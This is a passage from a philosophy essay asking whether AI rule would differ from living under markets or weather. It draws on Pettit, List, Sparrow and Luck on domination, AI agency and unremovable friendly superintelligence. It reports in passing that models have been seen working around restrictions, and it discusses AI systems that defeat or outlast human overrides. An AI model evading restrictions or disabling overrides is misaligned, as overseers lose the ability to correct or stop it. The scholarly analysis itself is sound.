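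It is less convincing as a picture of the labour market. Unlike a guard who takes away an option by locking a cell, an employer who offers somebody a job adds one, and Pettit does not count a refusable offer as interference. Vrousalis can reply that a worker with no other means of support can't sensibly refuse, because the state is guarding everything else she might live on. If so, his case is strong in countries where losing a job means destitution, but much weaker where unemployment benefits are generous.

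Vrousalis does not object to prices as such. He describes a cook whose boss, Bill, tells her to make an omelette with mushrooms instead of tomatoes. She obeys because she might get a rise if she does and the sack if she doesn't. Rosa gives a cook the same instruction in an economy where firms still compete for profits but taxes then make everyone's income roughly equal. This cook learns only that using tomatoes would waste resources that society could put to better use. A price can therefore tell people what is scarce without giving anyone power over them.

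### What each side would count as evidence

Taylor would ask how many employers a worker can reach, what she would lose by leaving, and whether she can find an equally good job. He reports that in the United States about 5 per cent of workers needed a state licence for their job in the 1950s, and 35 per cent do now. Pay in licensed occupations is 18 per cent higher than in comparable unlicensed ones, which he takes as a sign that licence holders have gained power over their customers and people trying to enter the trade.

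Figures like these would matter little to Vrousalis, because he points out that perfect competition can exist alongside great inequality of wealth. He would ask whether people without property can live without working for an owner. Testing Roberts's complaint would instead mean asking whether anyone, rich or poor, can ignore prices and stay in business.

Suppose a country with many competing employers introduced a basic income large enough to live on. Taylor would expect most domination at work to disappear. Vrousalis's argument would lose much of its force, though owners would still decide what to produce. Little would change by Roberts's test, since bakers would still have to make what people buy. The three could agree on all the facts about this country and still disagree about whether its people were free.

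They do agree that people acting together could change how markets affect them, and this matters more for premise 1. Even Hayek wrote his book because he feared that people would choose to replace the market with planning, whereas people can't choose to abolish hail.

### Drought and famine

Nobody causes a drought, but whether people starve in one often depends on what other people do. Suppose the harvest fails in Marta and Josef's district while the governor has a full granary. If he keeps it shut, his guards are turning hungry people away from grain they could otherwise eat. This removes an option as surely as a locked door does, though he might say he is only leaving people as the drought left them. If the granary is empty because nobody could have filled it, only the drought is to blame. But if his predecessor sold the grain to pay for a palace, the famine could have been prevented,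 like the flood behind the neglected levee.

If the governor may open or close the granary as he pleases, he has the same kind of power over hungry people as the official has over Josef, even if he opens it right away. A law that gives each household a fixed ration it can claim in court would change this, even if the amount of grain stayed the same.

Even the weather is now partly the result of human action. People have warmed the climate and made some droughts worse by burning coal, oil and gas. No driver or power company meant to do this. Like a market price, the damage comes from a vast number of separate choices, and governments can alter those choices by changing the rules.

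### Four causes of dearer bread

Lena buys six loaves a week. Bread goes up from 2.00 to 3.00 a loaf, which costs her another 312 a year. There are twenty bakeries in her town, and until now a loaf has cost 1.90 to make. The price could have risen for any of these reasons:

- **Drought:** The wheat harvest fails, and the cost of making a loaf rises to 2.90.
- **Competitive market:** The harvest is good, but fuel companies start buying wheat to make ethanol, and the cost rises to 2.90.
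- **Single seller:** Costs stay the same, but one man buys all twenty bakeries and puts up the price.
- **AI agency:** A public agency has the legal power to fix the price of bread. Its AI system calculates a price of 3.00, and every bakery has to charge it.

| Cause | Who could have chosen otherwise? | Who has to answer to Lena? | Can she go elsewhere? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drought | Nobody, as to the harvest; the government, as to reserves and relief | The government, for its reserves and relief | Yes, but bread costs the same everywhere |
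| Competitive market | No single baker or fuel company; lawmakers, as to fuel rules and relief | Lawmakers, at elections | Yes, but bread costs the same everywhere |
| Single seller | The owner | Nobody, unless a court or regulator can act against him | No |
| AI agency | Whoever can overrule the system or change its aims | The agency, if a court or the legislature can reverse its decision | No |

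In the drought and in the competitive market, no baker could have kept the old price for long. A baker who sells 500 loaves a day at 2.00 when they cost 2.90 to make loses 450 a day. If he charged 3.50, his customers would go to the other nineteen bakeries. Lena can't save money by changing bakeries, but because she can change, she doesn't have to be polite to any particular baker. Competition protects her from the bakers but not from the price. For help with the price, she has to turn to the government, which could subsidise bread or stop fuel companies from using wheat.

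The single seller now makes 1.10 on each loaf, up from 0.10, and he could have left the price alone. He can also choose to charge Lena 4.00 because she wrote to the newspaper about him. He has had power over her since he bought the last bakery, when bread still cost 2.00.

Suppose the AI agency's system has got the price right. Wheat will be short in the spring, and a price of 3.00 now will make the stocks last. If that is all the price does, it works like Rosa's instruction to the cook. But Lena can't tell whether this is so unless somebody shows her the reasons, and she can't buy bread at any other price. In that respect she is in the same position as with the single seller.

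The institutions around the system could put Lena in a much better position. The agency might have to publish its method and charge everyone the same price. A tribunal might have the power to set the price aside, and the legislature might have the power to abolish the agency. Hayek would probably still have disliked this arrangement, but part of what Lena needs is what he called the rule of law, under which government follows rules "fixed and announced beforehand". Such rules would stop the agency from charging her more for writing to the newspaper, though they would not by themselves give her any say in what the rules were.

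Alternatively, the agency's staff might be unable to explain the price, and the law might forbid them to change it. Then nobody could set a different price this week, and Lena might feel as she did in the drought. But somebody passed that law, and somebody chose the system's goal. They could have kept an override, just as the state could have repaired the levee. If the system has no will of its own and nobody is using it to get their way, Lena may be like the people living under Kandiyali's lottery, who have no master but don't govern themselves either.

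### How far markets and nature are uncontrolled

Premise 1 is true if it means that nobody controls the hail and no baker controls a competitive price, but not if it means that people can't control what such forces do to them. People exercise that control mostly through governments, slowly and often badly, and Lena can't do it alone. Many people in history had no such control because they lived under rulers they couldn't influence. But their example doesn't help Calvin much, because a peasant who went hungry outside a full granary was subject to whoever controlled the grain as well as to the weather.

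Premise 2 holds for hail, but it holds for markets only if people can leave a bad employer or seller and can change the rules, even according to republicans who favor markets. This is a problem for the replacement argument, which needs both premises, because the further markets are beyond anyone's control, the weaker the reason to think that people can live under them without losing any freedom. A defender could claim instead that people under markets were never free, but that would be a reason to reform markets.

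The argument also misdescribes what AI would replace. AI would take over from the people who set prices, manage grain reserves and write the rules for markets, not from natural events such as drought. Markets have so far also depended on human workers who can refuse to work. If AI took over with no override, people would lose the partial control they now have over how markets and nature affect them. That loss would be much greater in a country where voters can get the government to release grain reserves than in one where they never could.

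## Whether an AI system can dominate anyone

Premise 3 of the replacement argument is that being ruled by AI is the same kind of subjection as living with the weather. On Pettit's account, hail is not a master because it has no will. If AI systems have no will either, they can't be masters, and giving them the work of human officials might even make people freer.

The philosophers Sparks and Jayaram defend that last idea in *Rule by Automation* (2022). They use "rule by automation" to mean any system that replaces human discretion in administering or enforcing the law, or in judging cases under it. A red light camera that issues tickets is a simple example, and an algorithm that decides who gets bail is a more worrying one.

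### The case for automated officials

Republicans value the rule of law because it controls what officials can do. But someone has to decide which law fits a case and what it requires, and this gives officials some discretion. For example, the police may search people on "reasonable suspicion". The phrase is vague and courts often defer to the police, so officers largely decide for themselves whether to search a particular passer-by.

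Pettit thinks such discretion is acceptable under four conditions. People must be able to contest decisions and get abuses punished, and they must have good reason by local standards to trust the officials. Citizens must also have equal influence over the laws that bind officials, and those laws must rest on reasons everyone can accept. Sparks and Jayaram reply that the passer-by is still subject to the officer's will even when all four conditions hold. They also think the trust condition is very hard to meet. Pettit could say that a state can't work without discretion, so discretion must be compatible with freedom. Sparks and Jayaram answer that automation makes much of that discretion unnecessary.

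The main argument that AI systems cannot dominate anyone is that only agents can dominate on Pettit's definition, and automated systems are not agents because they have no will or intentions. Another argument is that automated systems apply the same rule to everybody, so people can plan and don't have to flatter them. Suppose a machine replaced the official who can seize Josef's crop, and it took crops only from farmers with unpaid taxes. Josef could attend any meeting he liked and would have no reason to sell anyone a horse cheaply.

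Sparks and Jayaram consider the objection that such systems are only tools for the people who set them up. They describe a bank whose system decides whether to lend by comparing each applicant's details with a standard of creditworthiness, without any human judgement. Suppose citizens have no influence over who runs the bank, customers can't contest its decisions, and the standard rests on reasons that not everyone could accept. Then the system just encodes the bankers' interests and doesn't promote non-domination.

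They conclude that an automated system can reduce domination if the people's representatives or their delegates introduce it, citizens can contest its decisions, and it gives weight only to factors everyone can accept. Appeals could go to a person or to another automated system. They admit that appeals to a person bring back discretion, and suggest that this may be a reason to automate appeals too. Even with human appeals, they think it matters that the first decision doesn't depend on anyone's will, because that decision can have consequences before anyone reverses it.

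This is a good argument for replacing some officials, but it gives little support to premise 3. A system that met these conditions would be under public control, as a law is in a democracy. People remain free under the automated tax collector partly because they control it, whereas hail doesn't take away their freedom even though nobody controls it. An AI system whose decisions nobody can override fails the condition that citizens can contest its decisions, so Sparks and Jayaram's argument doesn't cover it.

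### The people who direct the system

In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) argues that algorithms and the companies behind them already dominate people. He describes a man who uses a private browser to shop for an engagement ring so that targeted advertisements won't appear on his other devices and spoil the surprise. Hamilton compares him to a slave who flatters his master to avoid punishment.

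The comparison to a master is weak because nobody at the advertising company intends to spoil the proposal, and Hamilton accepts Pettit's view that interference has to be more or less intentional. His own example of harmless interference is a Metro passenger who takes a seat without knowing that it is another passenger's favourite. A company whose advertisement unintentionally gives away the ring is more like that passenger.

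Hamilton's political examples are better. Before an important election in Turkey, Elon Musk, who owns the social network X, complied with demands from Turkey's leaders to censor some content. People in Turkey had no authority over his decision. Musk can choose how to use this power, and the algorithm is one of his means. Users can delete their accounts, but Hamilton points out that they will still live under politicians whom other users helped to elect.

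Hamilton sees his argument as complementing that of Sparks and Jayaram, because they too accept that automation can transmit its creators' will. In *Political Equality and Algorithmic Rule*, the political theorist Müller (2023) challenges Sparks and Jayaram more strongly. She grants that automated rule may be more predictable and less discriminatory, because it limits how some people can use power over others, but the people who deploy the systems still have that power.

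The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes warehouses in which algorithms assign tasks and can cut workers' hours or dismiss them, usually with no way for the workers to contest this. It presents this as close to having a master, though no agent dominates the workers. *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy* (Muldoon and Raekstad, 2022) argues instead that, in similar arrangements in ride-hailing and food delivery, owners and managers dominate workers through the algorithms. This second explanation seems better wherever a manager could easily change the software. A worker who loses hours because of a setting is then in a different position from a farmer who loses a crop to hail, because someone could change the setting.

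Automation also changes how many people have discretion and how many claimants each of them can affect. Suppose a benefits office has 300 caseworkers who each decide 200 claims a year, 60,000 in all. A caseworker who dislikes divorced people can treat at most 200 claimants a year unfairly. If one automated system replaces the caseworkers, a person with the same dislike who sets its criteria can affect every divorced claimant among the 60,000. But if the criteria are public and hard to change, that person can't easily punish one claimant for being rude.

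Claimants therefore no longer have to please a caseworker, which is a gain in freedom, but they are now all exposed to the same distant person. Whether they are freer overall depends on whether they have any control over that person. The conditions about representatives and contestation are meant to give them that control.

### AI systems as agents

In all these cases, the AI system is a tool. Sparks and Jayaram recognise in a footnote that this might not always be so. They claim that people can't properly blame or resent an automated process, but concede that this would be false of highly advanced AI with "something equivalent to a will", a possibility they call "remote from our present concerns". The concession also affects their main argument, since they say that automated systems can't dominate because they have no will.

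Pettit's work with the philosopher Christian List on group agents offers a way to decide when something has the relevant kind of will. As List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, sets out their account, an intentional agent meets at least three conditions:

- It has states that represent how things are, which work as beliefs.
- It has states that represent how it would like things to be, which work as desires or goals.
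- It can act on its environment in pursuit of those goals, in line with those beliefs.

For example, someone who wants tea and believes there is some in the kitchen goes to the kitchen. This functional account defines an agent by what its states do, not by what it is made of. List says that he and Pettit introduce agency in their book with the example of a robot. It is therefore hard to maintain that, on Pettit's view, a machine could never dominate anyone.

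List uses a test for agency from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Something passes if we can usefully explain and predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs and goals to it. Volcanoes and the solar system fail because physics explains them better. A random crowd of pedestrians also fails, but companies and states pass. Dennett thought that passing the test is all there is to being an agent, while List treats it as good evidence that something meets the three conditions.

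A group can even act on a view that none of its members holds. Suppose a panel of three must stop a woman's benefit if she received a warning, missed an appointment and had no good excuse. The members vote on each question separately:

| Member | Did she receive a warning? | Did she miss an appointment? | Did she lack a good excuse? | Should the payments stop? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | No | Yes | Yes | No |
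| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Clara | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Panel, by majority on each question | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a panel stops a woman's payments even though every member thinks they should continue. If the panel dominates her, its members' individual wishes don't fully explain how. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that republican theorists accept that such groups can dominate people. They require a dominator to be able to act intentionally on beliefs and desires, but they don't require a group to have feelings. Someone who says that an AI system can't dominate because it isn't conscious therefore has to explain why a company can.

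One possible explanation is that companies consist of conscious people and AI systems do not. List notes that group agents are made up of people, whereas people usually just design and deploy AI systems. But he thinks this makes AI systems more independent of people. He compares AI designers to parents, who shape their children but can't normally be held responsible for what those children do as adults.

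#### Do the systems of 2026 qualify?

List accepts that weaker systems may be only advanced tools. A chess program has something like a goal, but it can't do much outside the game. The AI agents of 2026 fit the functional account much better. An agent told to repair a faulty program can make a plan, test a repair, detect that it has failed and try another. Developers have also reported cases of models finding ways around restrictions instead of stopping. Such behaviour is hard to explain without mentioning goals, and on List's account that is evidence that the systems have them.

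Critics reply that a language model is a "stochastic parrot": it produces statistically likely words without believing anything. It may, for instance, answer the same question differently when users reword it. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2024) answers that a model trained to predict words may develop internal states that work as beliefs, because an accurate map of the world helps with prediction. He cites research that found representations of space and time inside language models. So whether a particular system has stable beliefs and goals is largely an empirical question.

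Someone might also object that a computer program can't choose to interfere, because its code determines everything it does. List replies that physics may determine what a person's brain does just as fully, and we still explain people's actions by their choices. He focuses on whether a system's goals make a difference to its actions. Suppose an AI agent stops a payment to reduce fraud. It controls that action if it would not have stopped the payment without that goal, and would also have stopped it in similar circumstances with the goal.

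This seems to be enough for the agency that domination requires, though not for moral responsibility, for which List sets further conditions. A system's goals may last only as long as its task. But Pettit thinks a mugger dominates his victim only while the opportunity lasts, so a short-lived agent could presumably dominate for a short time.

To dominate someone, an AI system must be an agent and have uncontrolled power over that person's choices. Most AI agents have little power or work for people who can stop them. But control by an employer is different from control by the people affected. A plantation overseer had to obey the slaveholder, who could dismiss him at any time, but the slaves were still subject to the will of both men. Similarly, a benefits agency's ability to switch off its AI agent may do nothing to protect claimants from the agent or the agency.

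Pettit's requirement that dominators be aware of their power has an odd result for AI agents. If an agent has the technical access to delete a claimant's records but has no representation of this fact, it doesn't yet dominate her by means of that access. It might start to do so once it learns of the access, for example by reading a manual. Claimants would do better to ask what the system can do before it learns this.

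### Domination without a dominator

The arguments so far assume that domination always involves a dominator, which some republicans deny. Gädeke develops an alternative in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, where she argues that whether a mugger in a park dominates his victim depends on the society around them. If the police would pursue him whoever his victim was, she thinks he is dangerous but dominates nobody. His power is opportunistic, because it depends on nobody being around to stop him.

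She then imagines a sexist society that tolerates the mugging of women but punishes the mugging of men. The mugger there dominates the women he notices, because social norms support his power over them. A woman who hides behind a tree escapes him, but she is still subject to norms that treat her as inferior and that she has no say in. Gädeke calls this systemic domination, a form of structural domination that continues even when there is no mugger in the park.

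In a passage that Sparks and Jayaram quote, the legal philosopher Vincent Chiao says he thinks the main objection to slave law is that it declares one person to be another's inferior, not that it fails to protect the slave from possible interference. An automated system could apply such a law perfectly. Suppose a state replaces prejudiced clerks with a machine that rejects every application from members of a low caste, as the law requires. This removes the clerks' prejudice from the process, but the law still gives those applicants an inferior status.

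Sparks and Jayaram accept that if Gädeke is right, republicans have no special reason to favour automation. But they argue that people who care about equal status should favour it anyway, because an automated system never acts in bad faith. They also borrow Kolodny's idea that laws inherited from the dead have an advantage over laws made by the living, since the dead can't be anyone's social superiors. They say machines can't be either. This is plausible for a machine that applies fair rules, but it doesn't help the low caste, whose social superiors are other people.

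Gädeke writes that systemic domination is "not agent-less", because it comes from the daily behaviour of countless people who keep its norms going, even if none of them individually dominates anyone. Sparks and Jayaram go too far in taking her to mean that domination needs no agents. On her view, an AI system could carry out or strengthen such norms, but they would still depend on people. Pettit doesn't go as far as Gädeke, since he thinks social structures make domination possible but don't themselves dominate.

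Gädeke's account also barely covers the most extreme kind of AI rule. She treats status as something that people give or deny one another, and sets aside deities and aliens so powerful that humans couldn't control them. An AI system that no longer needed anyone's cooperation would be much like such an alien. If it treated all humans alike, none of them would have a lower status than any other, but none would have any say in the rules either. Its rule would in this respect be unlike a language, which Gädeke contrasts with disempowering norms, since a language constrains its speakers but they can all help to change it.

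### Five cases

These accounts give different verdicts on different systems:

| Case | Whose will might it carry? | Does it pursue goals itself? | Could it help to keep some people inferior? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red light camera | The council's | No | Yes, if the council puts cameras only where a despised group lives |
| Credit scoring model | The bank's | No, or hardly | Yes, if it marks down members of such a group |
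| AI agent deciding benefit claims | The benefits agency's | Yes, at least while it handles a claim | Yes, if the agency has it treat some groups as suspects |
| Market | No single person's | No | Yes, if the law leaves one class dependent on another |
| Asimov's Machines | Their makers', through the First Law | Yes | Not obviously, since they serve everyone |

The red light camera is the example that best supports Sparks and Jayaram's argument. It photographs every car that crosses the line after the light turns red, and being charming doesn't lower a driver's fine. If drivers can vote for the council and appeal against mistakes, they are freer under the camera than under a police officer who decides whom to stop.

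The credit scoring model is also a tool, but a private company controls it. Suppose Lena scores 590 and the bank lends only to people who score at least 600. Begging or shouting would not change her score. But the bank could lower the threshold to 580 tomorrow, so if anyone has power over her, it is the bank. How much power it has depends partly on whether she can get a loan elsewhere.

The AI agent deciding benefit claims could be both an instrument and an agent. Suppose it can request documents, search public records, choose which claims to investigate and suspend payments. If Lena can quickly reach an official who understands her case and can overrule the agent, she isn't at its mercy. But if officials approve whatever it decides, she is subject both to the agency and to a system that pursues its own goals within the task the agency gave it. If the agent meets List's conditions, she is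 no longer dealing with something like the weather, so premise 3 fails in her case.

A market has no will, so on Pettit's view it can't dominate anyone, though Vrousalis would count it as part of structural domination. The market comes closest of the five cases to supporting Calvin's comparison, but it isn't an AI system.

The Machines are clearly agents on List's account. They represent the world economy and how people respond to them, they pursue human welfare, and they change their answers to achieve it. The First Law still reflects what their makers wanted, but nobody can now redirect the Machines, so if they dominate anyone, they do so in their own right.

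A further possibility suits the replacement argument better than any of these five. Suppose people set up a system of fixed rules with no goals of its own and then permanently lose the ability to change it. Like the people under Kandiyali's lottery, they would have no master but would still have no say. Premise 3 is most plausible for this sort of system, which is very different from the highly capable AI that Calvin and Wolfram describe.

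### Does planning around resistance make a master?

Perhaps a force becomes a master when it can plan around people's resistance. Hail falls the same way whether or not Marta covers her crop with nets, but if Lena stops answering the benefits agent's messages, it might get the information from her landlord. The Machines similarly allow in advance for executives who will ignore their answers.

However, some forces adapt without planning. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics because the drugs kill the susceptible ones and leave the resistant ones to multiply. No bacterium anticipates what a doctor will do next. A planner can respond to something that people haven't done yet. If the benefits agent predicts that Lena will appeal, it can gather evidence against her before she decides to.

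Planning around resistance isn't enough for domination either. Suppose a traffic system is set to divert 1,000 drivers from a crowded bridge and predicts that one in three will ignore its advice, so it advises 1,500 drivers to take another route. The plan accounts for disobedience, but the advice is honest and every driver can still cross the bridge. If the system instead falsely tells them that the bridge has closed, it interferes with their choice by misrepresenting their options. If it can also close the bridge to anyone who ignores it, and nobody can stop it, it has something like a master's power over the drivers.

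A master also doesn't have to plan. The kindly slaveholder is still a master even if he has never thought about what he would do if a slave ran away. His power is secure partly because he could work out how to catch a runaway, but he doesn't have to use that ability.

Planning around resistance is therefore good evidence that something is an agent, and one of the clearest differences between a master and the weather. It also affects which remedies work. A farmer can learn from one hailstorm how to protect a crop from the next, but a precaution against a capable planner may fail as soon as the planner learns of it. A system that can predict when people will use an override may likewise be able to make it useless, as the Machines do. Whether the system then dominates them still depends on whether it can interfere with their choices and whether anyone else can control it.

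### Criticism without blame

Sparks and Jayaram are uneasy about their own conclusion. They expect that anyone who imagines being sent to prison by a machine will feel uncomfortable, even if the sentence is perfectly just. They look for an explanation in the relationship between officials and the people those officials judge.

One possible explanation is that officials have to live under their own decisions and machines do not. But judges are rarely put on trial, so this would count against many human courts too. The legal scholars Brennan-Marquez and Henderson suggest it is enough that the judge and the defendant could have been in each other's places. Sparks and Jayaram reply with the example of a society that picks some children at random to be its rulers for life. Everyone in it could have been a ruler, but nobody would call the rulers' decisions democratic.

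They prefer the explanation that people can judge a human official in return. A woman whose caseworker wrongly stops her benefit can tell him that he has treated her badly, and he may feel ashamed, so he is vulnerable to her opinion of him even though he has power over her. In a caste system, by contrast, part of what makes the lower castes inferior is that they aren't supposed to blame those above them.

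People can object that an automated system's rule is unfair or that it got the facts wrong, and they may even get it changed, but they can't make it feel blamed. Many people know a version of this from dealing with clerks who have no discretion, when there is nobody at the counter to blame. They can blame the designer, but the further the designer is from the decision, the easier it is to say, sometimes truthfully, that nobody could have foreseen it.

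Sparks and Jayaram aren't sure how much this matters. They suggest that a democratic community may need blame, but also that criticism may be enough, since a society isn't like a marriage. Being unable to blame the system doesn't show that it dominates anyone. Marta can't blame the hail either, and that doesn't make her less free. But a claimant who used to deal with a caseworker has lost a way of influencing the people who rule her. The replacement argument leaves out this loss because it compares AI with the weather rather than with the caseworker.

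Legal responsibility could make up for part of the loss. List discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts never held anyone responsible to a degree that seemed adequate. He thinks autonomous AI systems could leave similar gaps. He wants regulators to allow them in high-stakes settings only if their makers have engineered them to act as moral agents or someone else has accepted liability for them. A woman who wrongly lost her benefit could then get compensation, though the person who paid it might feel no shame.

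If engineers built a system that could respond to blame as a person does, people would regain some of the relationship they had with the caseworker. But the system would have something like a will, so the main reason for thinking it couldn't dominate them would no longer apply.

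## Whether a kind and far more capable AI would still be a master

Premise 4 of the replacement argument is that AI would serve people better than the forces they live under now. Nobody can know this in advance, but even if it is true, republicans could object that good treatment doesn't make people free, since they call a slave unfree even when his master is kind. Susan Calvin, by contrast, seems to think it more or less settles the matter that Asimov's Machines have ended war and famine.

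### Minsky's pets

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that once computers got control, people might never get it back. "If we're lucky," he said, "they might decide to keep us as pets." Many researchers who take this prospect seriously try to work out how to make such an AI friendly, so that it keeps caring about people's interests. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that people would be unfree even if these researchers succeeded. They would be like a dog that has the run of the house only because its kind owner allows it.

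Starting from Pettit's 1997 definition of domination, Sparrow argues that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. One objection is that a friendly AI's power would not be arbitrary, because the AI would interfere only when this was in people's interests. Sparrow thinks such power leaves people free only if they could resist it when it stopped serving them. On this reading, Asimov's Machines dominate people even under the 1997 definition, because nobody could resist them.

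Power therefore has to be "hostage to reason", and Sparrow thinks both parts of the phrase matter. A government that listens to reason justifies its decisions in terms that citizens accept. If it is also hostage to reason, citizens who reject its justification can stop it, as a last resort by overthrowing it. Suppose an AI held a public hearing before every decision and nearly always did what the hearing recommended. Sparrow sees some merit in an AI that carries out people's wishes like this. But if the AI could ignore any hearing without consequences, people would get their way only because it let them.

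The last step is that people could not overthrow a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. Sparrow takes this from the writers he is criticising, who want such an AI to be friendly because they expect it to outwit any attempt to limit its power. For the same reason, he thinks people would be at its mercy even if it were friendly. The argument doesn't apply to an AI that people can still stop, however clever it is.

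Sparrow suspects that writers on friendly AI overlook all this partly because they think of freedom as non-interference. He adds that some of their funding comes from technology companies and their founders, who already have great power over users. The funding might explain the oversight, but it isn't evidence that non-interference is the wrong idea of freedom.

### An AI that could never want to do harm

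Sparrow thinks engineers would face a dilemma if they tried to guarantee that an AI would never turn against people. If the AI could harm people but will never want to, people are still under its power. If its design makes it incapable of wanting to, they might be free, but he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that something so limited would be an agent or genuinely intelligent. Permanently setting the AI's desires would also mean setting its idea of what is good for people, which might come to differ from their own.

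The doubt about whether the AI is an agent is the weakest part of this reasoning. Most people cannot sincerely want to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents. If the AI were not an agent, it could not be a master on Pettit's account, which would help the replacement argument.

Pettit may also be more open to built-in limits than Sparrow is. Simpson (2017) notes in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that Pettit accepts an inner check on power if it makes the power's holder unable to use it, as a phobia can. A moral conviction isn't enough, because its holder could act against it. Perhaps engineers could give an AI something like a phobia, but they would have to choose the right kind. The First Law makes the Machines unable to harm humanity, yet they still caused the manager of the iodine plant to lose his job. To leave people free, an AI would have to be unable to overrule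 them, even for their own good. People could then remove it whenever they liked, and their freedom would no longer depend on its kindness.

The worry about fixed ideas is more serious. In Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House* (1879), Nora leaves her husband Torvald, who had power over her under the law and customs of the time. If engineers in 1879 had built a kind and unbeatable machine and permanently given it their own idea of what was good for a wife, it might have brought Nora home every time she left, entirely for her sake.

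### Luck's reply

The philosopher Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's argument in numbered steps, which come to this:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should not want a master.
3. A friendly super-AI would be a master, so people who should not want a master should not want such an AI.
4. People should therefore not want a friendly super-AI to exist.

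Luck thinks this argument matters a lot because some people regard becoming an AI's pet as the best that humanity can hope for from super-AI. Plane passengers accept a small risk of a crash because they expect to arrive safely, but they would not board if the best possible outcome were a hijacking that everyone survived.

He tests the argument by replacing the AI with God. He assumes only that God has at least as much power, knowledge and goodness as the AI, and this God may never intervene in the world. Nobody could overthrow God or meet God as an equal, and Sparrow has said that benevolence is not enough. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that God does not exist. People who would like God to exist, whether or not they believe God does, have to reject one of the premises.

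Some people will accept that conclusion. Others may reply that God is good by definition in this argument, whereas people would have to find out whether an AI was good. Building a super-AI would also give it power, whereas hoping that God exists gives nobody power. These differences are reasons to fear the AI more, but they don't show that people would be free under God. Luck's parallel therefore counts against the view that unchecked power is always a decisive reason to wish its holder did not exist.

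Luck accepts premise 3 of his reconstruction and rejects premise 1. He describes two futures in which people use a friendly super-AI to transform themselves and become decadent. To protect their luxuries, they decide to attack any alien civilisation that has a super-AI or is close to having one. In one, the AI can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, even though the AI dominates people in it.

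He concludes that people should want optimal rather than maximal freedom, meaning as much freedom as they can have while something could still stop them for the right reasons. The right kind of AI would not prevent every wrong, because interference has downsides. It would leave alone a parent who scolded a child a little too harshly but would stop one who burned a child with a cigarette.

Republicans can agree about the cigarette, since a law against burning children doesn't dominate parents who share control of the law. The attack on the aliens is harder, because humanity has decided on it and no human institution is left to object. A republican could still be glad that the AI stopped it, since the aliens' freedom matters too. But the AI's power to stop the attack may also be a power over everything else people do, including in the centuries before they think of attacking anyone. Luck's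 example gives republicans much less reason to want the AI to have that broader power.

This AI also fits badly with premise 4 of the replacement argument. It acts for somebody else's sake, against what the people it rules see as their interests. An AI that was only good at serving people might have helped to plan the attack.

Luck says that developing a friendly super-AI may well be very bad. He claims only that the loss of freedom would not be what made it bad, provided that the right kind of agent caused the loss, and he isn't particularly confident that a friendly super-AI would be the right kind. This is much less than Calvin needs, because Luck accepts that people would lose freedom and argues that the loss could be worth it.

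### Parents and children

Luck also appeals to the philosopher Gheaus (2020), who argues in *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination* that parents can't bring up children well without some power to act against their interests and get away with it. Parents make too many decisions, too quickly, to put the child first every time. Families also share their lives, so a parent must sometimes be free to choose a day out that the child would not have chosen. Officials could prevent every misuse of this power only by watching families so closely that they destroyed the intimacy children need. Gheaus concludes that some domination of children is justified but still regrettable.

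To keep it to a minimum, she proposes large changes to family life. She particularly objects to parents' monopoly of care, which lets them dismiss a nanny the child loves or cut off a friendly neighbour. She wants every child to have lasting relationships with several adults who can't exclude one another, perhaps through compulsory day care or non-religious godparents. A child whose parents treated her badly would then have somebody else to turn to.

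Luck mentions that Gheaus wants as little domination as possible, but this aim counts against the AI he has in mind. A super-AI that nobody can remove would have the kind of monopoly she wants to abolish. She also tolerates some power because intimacy requires it, and adults don't need intimacy from whoever governs them.

Gheaus's account suggests a weakness in the argument that a super-AI may decide for adults because they would be like children next to it, an argument Luck notices but doesn't make. Parents may decide for children because children are still becoming able to run their own lives, and children should get more say as they do. Being less clever than somebody else doesn't give that person the same authority, so a woman of ordinary intelligence keeps the right to choose her job even if her neighbor is a genius.

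### If power is enough, is anyone free?

Sparrow's argument depends on the idea that power can make people unfree even if nobody uses it. Simpson thinks this idea makes freedom impossible. He imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could overpower the slave together, though none could do it alone. If one master is hostile and the other two are kind, the slave depends on the kind ones not to join the hostile one. If all three are kind, he still depends on their goodwill and would still be wise to flatter them.

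Simpson then imagines a Dalit, a member of India's lowest castes, drawing water from a village well. Upper-caste villagers once lynched Dalits for this, but everyone in this village now rejects caste. The villagers could still overpower him if they acted together, and only their own convictions stop them. If convictions don't count as a check on power, the villagers dominate him. By the same reasoning, people dominate one another even in a society of saints, and no king is free, since his subjects could overpower him together.

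Republicans can't easily deny that unorganised groups have such power, because they themselves say that citizens are free under a state only if those citizens can resist it together. Simpson argues that people who can do that can also crush any individual. Dowding had already raised a related objection in *Republican freedom, rights, and the coalition problem*, and Kolodny has since made a similar one.

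Lovett and Pettit (2019) reply in *Preserving Republican Freedom* with the example of a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Suppose two men who live nearby would each like to attack her, but neither could do it alone. Like the café customers who don't realise that they would all join in, the men don't dominate her unless they know that they share this wish. They must also see a way to act on it together. In a healthy society, finding out is risky for either of them, because a man who suggests an attack to the wrong neighbour may be shunned or reported. The citizens of a good democracy know that others will support a protest against an abusive government, but they don't expect support for an attack on an innocent person, and anyone who proposed one would probably meet opposition.

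In his 2026 paper, Pettit puts the point as a difference between what is possible for somebody and what might happen. If Lena's neighbour has a key to her flat, he can walk in tonight. If he has no key, he might still steal one some day. Lena may worry about both, but he already has power over her only in the first case.

This answers the charge that everybody dominates everybody, but it also implies that the three kind masters don't dominate their slave if they have not agreed on a plan and don't know how they would. Lovett and Pettit accept that he may still have good reason to fear them, because they could so easily agree on one. It is hard to see why he should care much about this kind of freedom.

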